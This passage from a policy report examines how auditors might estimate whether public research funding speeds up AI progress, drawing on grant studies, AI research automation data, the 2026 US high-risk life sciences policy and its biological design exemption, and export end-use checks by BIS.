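They found that government funding crowds in private research, with a 10% increase in government-funded research leading to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. In American aerospace, they estimate that $3.03 billion of defense research in 2002 brought in another $1.95 billion from companies, an additionality of about 1.6. Some of the effect crossed borders. For instance, more American funding for chemical research also raised private chemical research in Germany, so an auditor who counts only domestic companies will miss part of a program's effect.

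These percentages don't transfer neatly to AI. A 10% rise in federal AI research outside defense would be about $330 million. If private AI investment then rose by 5%, companies would add about $5.5 billion, or more than $16 for each public dollar, which is hard to believe. The estimate relies on industries such as aerospace, where the government pays for a much larger share of the research than it does in AI. It is decent evidence that public research money tends to increase private research, but a poor guide to the size of that increase in AI.

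More research spending doesn't mean proportionally more progress. American defense research spending rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points. Productivity is a poor stand-in for dangerous capabilities, but an auditor still needs to estimate how much progress the extra money buys, as well as how much was spent.

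The best evidence on individual grants comes from the Energy Department's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds research at small firms. Firms that win grants often do well afterwards, but that may only mean that officials chose good firms. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Energy* (2020) calls this the "picking winners" problem. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) avoids it by comparing firms ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff. Energy officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get money, and a separate office set the cutoff. The firms on either side were therefore much alike, and later differences between them could be attributed to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

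*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), written for the department, covers more than 4,500 firms that applied for grants between 1995 and 2013. An initial grant, worth up to $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. It also left winners with about 15% more revenue and 19% more employees than they would otherwise have had. The effect on patents is less certain. The 2019 report gives an increase of about 250%, weighting patents by how often later ones cite them, while the National Academies cite the 2017 paper for an increase of at least 30%.

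The larger follow-on grants, worth up to $1 million, had much less effect. Howell found no significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. They did raise patenting, but by much less per dollar than the initial grants, and the result lost significance once the sample included firms that had won before. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-round winners never applied for the larger grant, and that there was adverse selection among applicants, with stronger firms tending not to apply. Repeat winners also benefited less from the initial grant, whose effect on patents fell by 20% with each earlier award.

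If AI grants work the same way, additionality is highest for a small grant to a young firm with few other sources of money, and lowest for a company that can raise billions from investors. The same is probably true of protective work. CSIS lists interpretability and cybersecurity among the research areas that offer companies little short-term return, so public money there may pay for work that nobody else would do.

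An agency could repeat Howell's study on its own AI grants if it kept the scores of the applicants it rejected and tracked what happened to them. Outsiders would have trouble getting this data, since Howell could use the department's confidential rankings only by working there as an unpaid employee. The method also fails for one-off programs, such as building a single supercomputer, because there are no near-winners to compare with.

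### What drives AI progress

Additionality is the amount of extra activity a program causes. How much that activity speeds up AI depends on what the program supplies: computing power, algorithms, data or skilled people.

Computing power is the easiest to count. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if a subsidy permanently added 1% to sales, sales would reach any given level about four days earlier.

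Algorithms are the methods developers use to build and train models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines algorithmic progress as the gains in efficiency that let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation, including gains from better data. This progress may now matter more than extra chips. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If that count includes later fine-tuning, those models fall below the threshold in California's SB 53, and an auditor who used the same threshold would overlook public programs that helped to build them.

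Kaplan also compared three OpenAI models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. Most of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets rewarded for good ones. A publicly funded improvement to reinforcement learning could therefore raise capability more than a large donation of chips for pretraining.

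But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An auditor should therefore consider both the models that people train on a public supercomputer and the methods they may discover with it, since those methods can be used everywhere else.

The best recent test of how much data contributes to AI progress is *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better methods also made much larger training runs possible,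 so the ratio probably does not hold at the frontier. Even so, a government can release a data set for very little money, and any developer can copy it. A unique public collection, such as decades of laboratory measurements, might speed up a capability considerably while barely appearing in a budget.

Skilled people are harder to trace. A grant may fund a graduate student who joins an AI company four years later, after the project has closed. Moretti and colleagues note that Silicon Valley companies also recruit from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency.

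Owners can easily move computing from one use to another, which also complicates an audit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the computing this freed went to other models. Similarly, an agency that gives a company computing for something harmless, such as weather forecasting, may free the company's own chips for something else. The auditor would need to look at the company's total computing, since the public share may appear harmless on its own.

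### A rough estimate of the time gained

An auditor can combine these pieces into a rough figure for how much sooner AI progress arrives because of a program. The formula below is an illustration of scale, not an established method:

**months brought forward per year = 12 × e × a × (P ÷ S)**

- P is the program's yearly spending.
- S is all yearly spending on the same goal, public and private.
- a is additionality.
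- e is the responsiveness of progress to spending. If e is 0.5, then 10% more spending makes progress about 5% faster.

The program causes a × P in extra spending, and dividing this by S gives that spending's share of the total. Multiplying the share by e gives the change in speed, and multiplying that by 12 converts it to months.

A value of 0.5 for e is a guess, but it is close to the exponents in one model of AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Adding 1% to computing alone then speeds up progress by about 0.45%, and adding 1% to labor alone speeds it up by about 0.55%. Adding 1% to both speeds it up by 1%, so 0.5 would be too low for a program that supplies both. The exponents are themselves assumptions about how research works inside an AI company.

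The table uses e = 0.5 and a = 1. For S, the first two rows use CSIS's figure of $109 billion for private AI investment in 2024. The third row is hypothetical.

| Program | P | S | Time brought forward per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One research call, the size of a 2026 call under the Genesis Mission | $293 million | $109 billion | about 12 hours |
| All federal AI research outside defense | $3.3 billion | $109 billion | about 5.5 days |
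| A program that makes up 20% of spending on one narrow capability | $20 million | $100 million | 1.2 months |

The figure for S is out of date and too broad. Private investment has grown since 2024, and if the total is now $500 billion, the estimate for the $293 million program falls to about two and a half hours. But much of that investment goes to companies that don't advance the frontier, and excluding them would raise the estimate. Additionality also matters, but not enough to change the conclusion. Applying the aerospace figure of 1.6 raises the original estimate from 12 hours to about 19.

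What the auditor includes in S matters far more. In the table, a $20 million program gains about 75 times as much time as a $293 million one because few others are paying for the same thing. That result holds only if the narrow capability depends on specialized work. If general-purpose models would soon acquire it anyway as they improve overall, then S should include part of the spending on those models, and 1.2 months is far too high. An auditor should probably calculate both versions and explain which is more believable for that capability.

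The formula is also least reliable for programs whose effect depends little on their budget. For a release of unique data, P may be close to zero. For training people, the effect comes years after the spending. A government award might also reassure investors and bring in far more private money than the award itself. Howell's evidence counts somewhat against this, since grants in the energy program did not seem to work by certifying a firm's quality to investors. A Pentagon contract with a well-known AI company could be different, because the company can also expect future sales.

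Breakthroughs are the hardest case. The formula assumes that a dollar buys an average amount of progress, but a few projects produce ideas that change the whole field. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and argues that such ideas come years apart while most progress is incremental. If so, the formula is fairly accurate for most programs but greatly underestimates the one that funds the next such idea. The federal government funded neural network research for decades, and no calculation from its annual budgets would have predicted what that research led to.

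### What if AI does the research?

AI companies are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, better AI will produce better AI, and a small speedup might have a large effect. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the usual way to model this. Researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research, and call the result r. If r is above 1 once AI does the research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress slows.

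If a program gained 12 hours, a high r would leave that gain roughly unchanged, because the whole curve would move about 12 hours earlier. But much more progress would happen in those 12 hours, so defenders would lose more of the time they need. Programs that help automate AI research would matter most, because any capabilities that follow from automation would also arrive sooner.

There is good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work of AI research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary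 by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task: making the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task is easier than most research because the goal and scoring are fixed in advance. Anthropic reports that its models are still much weaker than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

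It is less clear that any of this has made AI capabilities grow faster. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found good evidence that companies are quickly automating their research, but much less on how far this speeds up capabilities. Independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend.

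Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The speedup began well before agents were doing much of the research, so it is weak evidence that automation is compounding.

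Bottlenecks could explain why so much extra work has had so little visible effect. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks hardest to automate, and expects computing to become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed over six months in 2026 needed at least one human intervention. Epoch AI has suggested that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back millions of virtual researchers.

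There is also a dispute about how much of the acceleration inside companies comes from AI. METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's research with unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli reports that METR estimated AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration there, but argues that the true share is below 50%, because a company has good reason to buy more computing for researchers who become more productive. If Tadepalli is right, public programs that supply computing for research deserve more of an auditor's attention than they would if METR's estimate were correct.

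Estimates of r are uncertain for a related reason. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Because companies have kept enlarging their runs, past efficiency gains may look bigger than they would have been with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies seem to measure their gains every few months, before their runs have grown much. He asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

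Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of figures that would help an auditor: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing. Publishing the details may be hard. In the METR assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. A government that published a thorough audit of its AI programs could face the same problem, since the most useful findings might themselves speed up AI.

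## What does the oversight of dangerous biology research teach?

Biologists faced findings too dangerous to publish in full well before AI companies did. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that the mousepox virus they had altered for this purpose killed vaccinated mice. No rule had required their funders to ask whether the work might defeat a vaccine. Over the next 25 years the US government built a system in which science agencies check their own grants for this kind of danger. Unlike the arms control statements, the system covers civilian research and applies to each grant before it is paid.

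### How funders came to check their own grants

The usual starting point is *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report known as the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread, and recommended that scientists review these experiments before doing them. The committee relied mostly on scientists to govern themselves. The government set up a biosecurity advisory board the same year but did not yet tell agencies to search their own grants for dangerous research.

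That changed in 2012, after two teams funded by NIH altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. A new policy told agencies to check their grants for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, passed much of the work to universities and other research institutions. The notice in the Federal Register (2014) gave them a year to prepare, and NIH required each one to have a standing review committee by September 2015.

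A list of 15 agents leaves out every other pathogen, including those not yet discovered. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, added a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that research has made more transmissible or more deadly. An HHS funding agency that wanted to support work involving these pathogens had to refer the project to a department-level review group.

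Very few projects got that far. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from HHS's preparedness office, lists four referrals between 2017 and 2024. Two of the projects received funding in 2019, including one that, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, studied how H7N9 bird flu spreads through the air. The review group judged the riskiest parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed, and NIH's infectious disease institute did not fund those parts. The group therefore rejected at least part of half the projects it reviewed, which is a much better record than that of the arms control statements, but it reviewed too few projects.

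The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), when there had been three referrals. A funding agency had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use one of these pathogens, but the department had never explained the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* lists GAO's recommendations, which included writing down a standard for the phrase and telling Congress and the public who takes part in the reviews. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that too little was known about the group's members for GAO to tell whether they had the expertise for the job.

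The Biden administration merged and widened the older policies in May 2024. The new rules would have sent more studies to special review, though they were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). On May 5, 2025, the day before the rules were due to start, President Trump signed an executive order to replace them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already written plans and procedures for the 2024 rules. NIH withdrew its notice on how to apply them, and the replacement took more than 14 months.

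### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a 12-page document dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
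- disrupting a helpful immune response, or making a vaccine less effective;
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Much of this comes from the Fink report. The main change is that the policy no longer has a list of pathogens, so it covers work on any agent if that work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Its example of such a consequence for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

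The policy bans research that seeks one of these outcomes, achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. If the research only "could potentially" lead to one, the government may fund it after a review. The policy explains potential as a non-trivial likelihood, as judged by scientists who know the subject, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is roughly the kind of standard GAO asked for. But the policy never defines "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that can go to review. A footnote also tells readers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm, so a project's benefits may affect whether it counts as dangerous.

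A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. A negative attestation is a signed statement that it does not.
2. If the answer is "maybe", a review committee at the researcher's institution helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Whatever the answer, an institutional official certifies the application as accurate and truthful.
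3. The funding agency checks the attestation and looks for risky projects that the researcher missed. If it is considering a flagged project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it will not produce a banned outcome.
4. A single independent review body for the whole government studies these papers and makes a recommendation, with a target of 90 days. Emergencies and national security projects can get a faster review, within 30 days.
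5. After an award, the institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The review body is only partly independent. The funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and the agency that wants to fund the project still makes the decision. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a separate board, and agencies could not override its refusals. But the current policy requires the review body to name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations, which partly addresses GAO's complaint about secrecy.

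The body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none and still comply. If it audited the full 25%, a researcher who signed one false attestation would have a 25% chance of being audited, and a researcher who signed five would have a 76% chance of being audited at least once. An audit could still miss that an attestation was false, especially because the policy does not ask researchers to explain a negative answer.

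Anyone who breaks the reporting rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. The penalties cover both deliberate false attestations and failures to "recognize and report" dangerous work that nobody had anticipated, so an honest mistake could close a laboratory. Grant terms must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, which is language from the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from people who lied to get its money, and a whistleblower can bring the case. Congress, by contrast, had excluded the courts from any role in the arms control statements.

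It is too early to say how well any of this works. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, told researchers that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. They were still paused in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The policy's deadline for creating the review body was October 18. Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance, although another passage in the policy gives them until mid-January. It is unclear whether either autumn deadline was met. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees, but the CITI Program, which trains research staff, points out that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need one.

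### A grant for a biological design model

The policy addresses AI in one short passage. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research unless the work involves an entity of concern, meaning a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a security risk. The exemption covers building models and software, and expressly covers using them to design new biological agents. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent resulting from such work, if the agent would meet one of the definitions.

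Suppose a university team asks NIH for $2 million to train a model that designs better shells for the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The patient's immune system often destroys these viruses before they can deliver the treatment, so the team wants shells it won't recognize. This work is medically useful, but a model good at it might also help someone design a harmful virus that escapes immunity, which is close to the second outcome on the list.

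The project is life science research, so the lead researcher still has to evaluate it and sign an attestation. The researcher answers no, because the project creates no biological agent. The university certifies the application. NIH reads the attestation, checks the names of any foreign partners, and can award the money. The team trains the model and posts it online for anyone to download. Nobody has had to ask what else the model can design, who might use it, or whether the team should test it before release.

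| Proposed work | What the policy requires | Does the review body see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model and publish it | Attestation and certification | Only if a random audit picks it |
| The same, with part of the work in a country of concern | The agency must refuse | No |
| Train the model, then make designs that could meet the definition | Full assessment and risk plan | Yes |
| Make such designs later, from the published model, under a new federal grant | Full assessment and risk plan | Yes |
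| Make such designs at a company with no federal research money | Nothing binding | No |

Review therefore stops when the model is finished and starts again only if someone with federal funding wants to build what it designed. A team that expected difficulty in review could also split its work into a computational grant and a laboratory grant, just as weapons sponsors could have split a large program. The laboratory grant would still go to review, but by then the model might be public.

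There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a reviewer can judge a specific organism much more easily than everything a model might one day propose. The government also wants more of this research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority area of the Genesis Mission. But the case depends on a reliable check when someone turns a design into an organism, and the policy provides one only for federally funded institutions. In June 2026 a group of technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked lawmakers to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. Such a law would reach some of the people whom grant rules cannot, and the exemption would be easier to defend if the law were already in place.

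The exemption was probably deliberate. The federal biosecurity advisory board was already discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster when Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported on its draft recommendations. The 2026 policy instead directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy sets no date for the group's first meeting, requires no report from the group, and gives it no power over grants. The policy as a whole is due for review at least every four years, but AI can change a great deal in that time. ChatGPT was released less than four years before the policy came out.

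### Vague wording and paused projects

Most of the public criticism concerns the policy's breadth. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control of this research for more than a decade, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to chill infectious disease research in general. Scientists had already complained about vague wording when the executive order came out in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so the government had over a year to fix it.

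The critics' best evidence is the set of projects paused under that order. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects were on hold from 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable. These projects were probably paused because tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, and making an agent resistant is on the list of outcomes. Some of the other paused projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

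The 2017 framework produced four referrals in about seven years, while the 2025 order led to 40 pauses within months. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier framework covered only potential pandemic pathogens. The difference arose because officials had changed the definition of dangerous research and who suffered the consequences of a mistake, not because laboratories had become ten times as dangerous. Under the old framework, an institute that kept quiet could fund its project without delay. Under the new policy, a researcher with a borderline idea has to choose between months of review and a small chance of losing five years of funding. Many will probably drop the idea, so the policy could have a chilling effect even if no official ever refused a grant.

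The government's reply, in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in the Wall Street Journal that some research is too risky to pursue at all, and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable for assessing the risk. The American Society for Microbiology disagrees with the remedy. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather pay for safer facilities and training than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease.

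Bhattacharya's principle is sound, but it does not determine which experiments are too risky, and assurances about the policy's intent do little to help a tuberculosis laboratory that has been idle for a year. Clear guidance from the agencies, with worked examples of experiments that are too risky and experiments that are not, would answer much of the criticism, though the record since 2012 suggests that the government finds such examples harder to write than principles.

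### What carries over to AI

A funder of AI research could define dangerous work by its outcome, as the policy does. Cost thresholds and lists of pathogens both left out dangerous work, and a computing threshold would leave out dangerous AI work too. An agency could instead ask whether a project aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. It would first need to define "substantial risk".

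Attestation would also work for AI programs. It takes little effort and puts one person's name to each decision, unlike the unexplained list of 76 weapons programs in 1977. The biology version would be stronger if researchers had to add a sentence explaining their reasoning and if the policy set a minimum audit rate as well as a maximum. Review outside the funding agency also looks worthwhile, because the 2017 group rejected parts of two out of four projects, but it is harder to say who should do this review for AI.

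Institutions that take federal life science money must also report their privately funded gain-of-function work to the government every year. This provision is less obvious than the others but may be more useful than any of them. A similar term in AI grants and contracts would let an agency learn about a company's private research.

The threat behind such a term would be weaker in AI, though. A university biology department would struggle to survive five years without federal grants, so it will put up with a lot of paperwork. A large AI company raises most of its money from investors and could decline the grant. Federal grant rules would therefore have little effect on the frontier companies, though they would tightly bind academic AI laboratories, unless the government also used its purchases or its control over chips and land as leverage.

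AI capabilities are also much more general than the properties of a pathogen. A virologist can usually say which experiments are meant to make a virus more transmissible. In AI, a better method for planning or writing code improves the model at many tasks at once, including cyberattack. If the test were whether experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" that a project will contribute to a dangerous capability, most research on making models more capable would qualify, and reviewers would face the tuberculosis problem on a far larger scale. Almost nothing would qualify if a single project had to produce the capability by itself. An auditor of AI grants would have to ask how much a project adds to a capability, which the biology rules provide no way to measure.

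The other difficulty is that developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. No attestation at the proposal stage would have included the signs that led OpenAI to restrict its Astra model. Biology has surprises too, as the mousepox study showed, which is why it has the rule about stopping work and reporting within 24 hours. An AI funder could adapt that rule by requiring grantees to name the relevant tests in advance, run them during training and again before release, and halt if a result exceeds an agreed threshold. Testing before release matters more than it would in a laboratory, where a researcher can destroy a dangerous sample, because a team cannot take back a model that it has posted online and other people have copied.

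## What do export end-use checks teach?

Biology reviewers judge a project mainly by what it might produce. Export officials also have to judge who will receive a product and what the buyer will do with it, and they have done this for decades with dual-use goods such as lasers and computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the bureau processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, taking an average of 62 days for each.

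### How officials judge a license application

Most American exports need no license from BIS. To find out whether one does, an exporter compares the item's technical specifications with the Commerce Control List and then looks up the destination, since the government may restrict an item for an adversary and let an ally buy it freely. If the sale needs a license, the application goes through the steps in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part of the federal export regulations:

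1. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly and asks for anything missing. It then makes a decision itself or refers the application to other agencies.
2. The Defense, Energy and State Departments may review any application. Energy concentrates on nuclear items, for example, and Defense on items with military uses. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must cite a legal basis, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
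3. If the agencies disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. An agency that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board chaired by the secretary of commerce, and finally to the president.
4. BIS must settle the application or send it to the president within 90 days, although the clock stops for some inquiries.

The regulations still list ACDA, the defunct arms control agency, among the reviewers.

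Reviewers consider the item, its end use, the reliability of everyone involved in the sale, and any relevant intelligence. Whether they begin by presuming approval or denial depends on the item and the destination. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, an applicant facing a presumption of denial has to supply enough evidence to overcome it. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, they presume neither. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) applied all three standards to Americans who supply or service certain chipmaking equipment abroad. Officials presumed denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, except for some foreign-made equipment, for which they presumed approval. They judged other applications case by case.

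A license covers only the items, uses and parties named in the application. It normally lasts four years, and BIS can revoke it without notice. A false statement in the application makes the license void from the start. Officials can attach conditions, such as a duty to report or a ban on showing the technology to employees from certain countries. The exporter must pass the conditions on to the buyer in writing.

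BIS can inspect the buyer before or after the sale. In a pre-license check, an official checks whether the buyer exists, is reliable and has described the purchase truthfully. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS considers that when deciding whether to grant the license. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery to see whether the item is where it should be and whether the buyer is using it as promised.

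BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, but only 54 were pre-license checks, or roughly one for every 560 applications. Officials therefore decide nearly every application from documents and intelligence, and learn later, if at all, whether the buyer told the truth.

### Rules for items on no list

Any list of dangerous items leaves something out, as the biology policy's list of 15 agents did. Export law deals with this through "catch-all" rules. An exporter needs a license even for an ordinary pump or laptop that is on no control list if it knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the item for nuclear explosives, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. BIS can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a license because the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

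In the missile, chemical and biological cases, officials must refuse a license if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon. They consider the specific end use, how much the item would contribute, what assurances the buyer has given, and the importing country's record on nonproliferation. The nuclear rules add some shrewder tests:

- whether the item suits the stated use, and whether that use suits the buyer;
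- whether the buyer has used secret or illegal methods to obtain goods;
- whether officials have refused the buyer before, or the buyer has diverted earlier shipments.

These rules come closer than the biology policy to addressing how much one project adds to a capability. But they set no numerical threshold for "material contribution", so officials still have to use their judgment.

The catch-all depends on what the exporter knows, and BIS explains in its "Know Your Customer" guidance how much an exporter has to find out. A company that sees no "red flags" may rely on what its customer says and need not investigate. It must inquire if it sees one, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine training, or a freight company named as the final destination. A company may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to keep customers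 from discussing how they plan to use the product.

A BIS (2025) policy statement applied these rules to AI. Selling advanced chips to a cloud provider can require a license if the seller knows that the provider will use them to train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A chip seller will seldom know that much, and even a customer training a general-purpose model may not know how the model will be used.

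The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has a similar structure, with a common list of items but national licensing authorities. Its catch-all rules cover weapons of mass destruction and, for countries under an arms embargo, military uses. An exporter who becomes aware of such a use must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a license. The regulation also covers unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that a buyer may intend for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This is closer to the problem of AI, since the danger comes from software and how its owner uses it. Before granting a license, a national authority must check whether another member state has refused essentially the same sale. It may approve the sale anyway, but it must consult that state first and then explain its decision to the others.

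### What auditors found

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published two audits of end-use checks in 2026. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), the one on China, found that officers carry out post-shipment verifications on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. BIS managers had not made sure that the open verifications the auditors reviewed were carried out. They also did not consistently approve finished verifications on time, and they made poor use of the results to hold possible violators accountable. BIS accepted both recommendations.

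The 1% figure probably makes coverage look worse than it is. When the inspector general used a similar figure for all American exports in an earlier audit, BIS reasonably objected that most exports are outside its authority and that many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The share of high-risk shipments that officers check would be more useful, but BIS rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push staff to rush.

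That earlier audit, the Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), came out in May and describes the work in more detail. It covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS was already refusing to license high-risk exports to the two countries, so its staff looked mainly for goods that might reach them through other countries.

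| Rating | Meaning | Checks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer was following the license and the rules | 544 | No action needed |
| Unfavorable | Signs of misuse or diversion | 38 | In 7 cases staff opened no investigative lead, though BIS guidance required one |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | Staff put 26 on an internal watch list promptly and 15 not at all |

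The other 53 unverified cases reached the watch list at least two months late, and the slowest took 706 days. Staff added 19 names only after the auditors asked about them. During these delays, a company that had refused to let an inspector in could apply for another license without extra screening.

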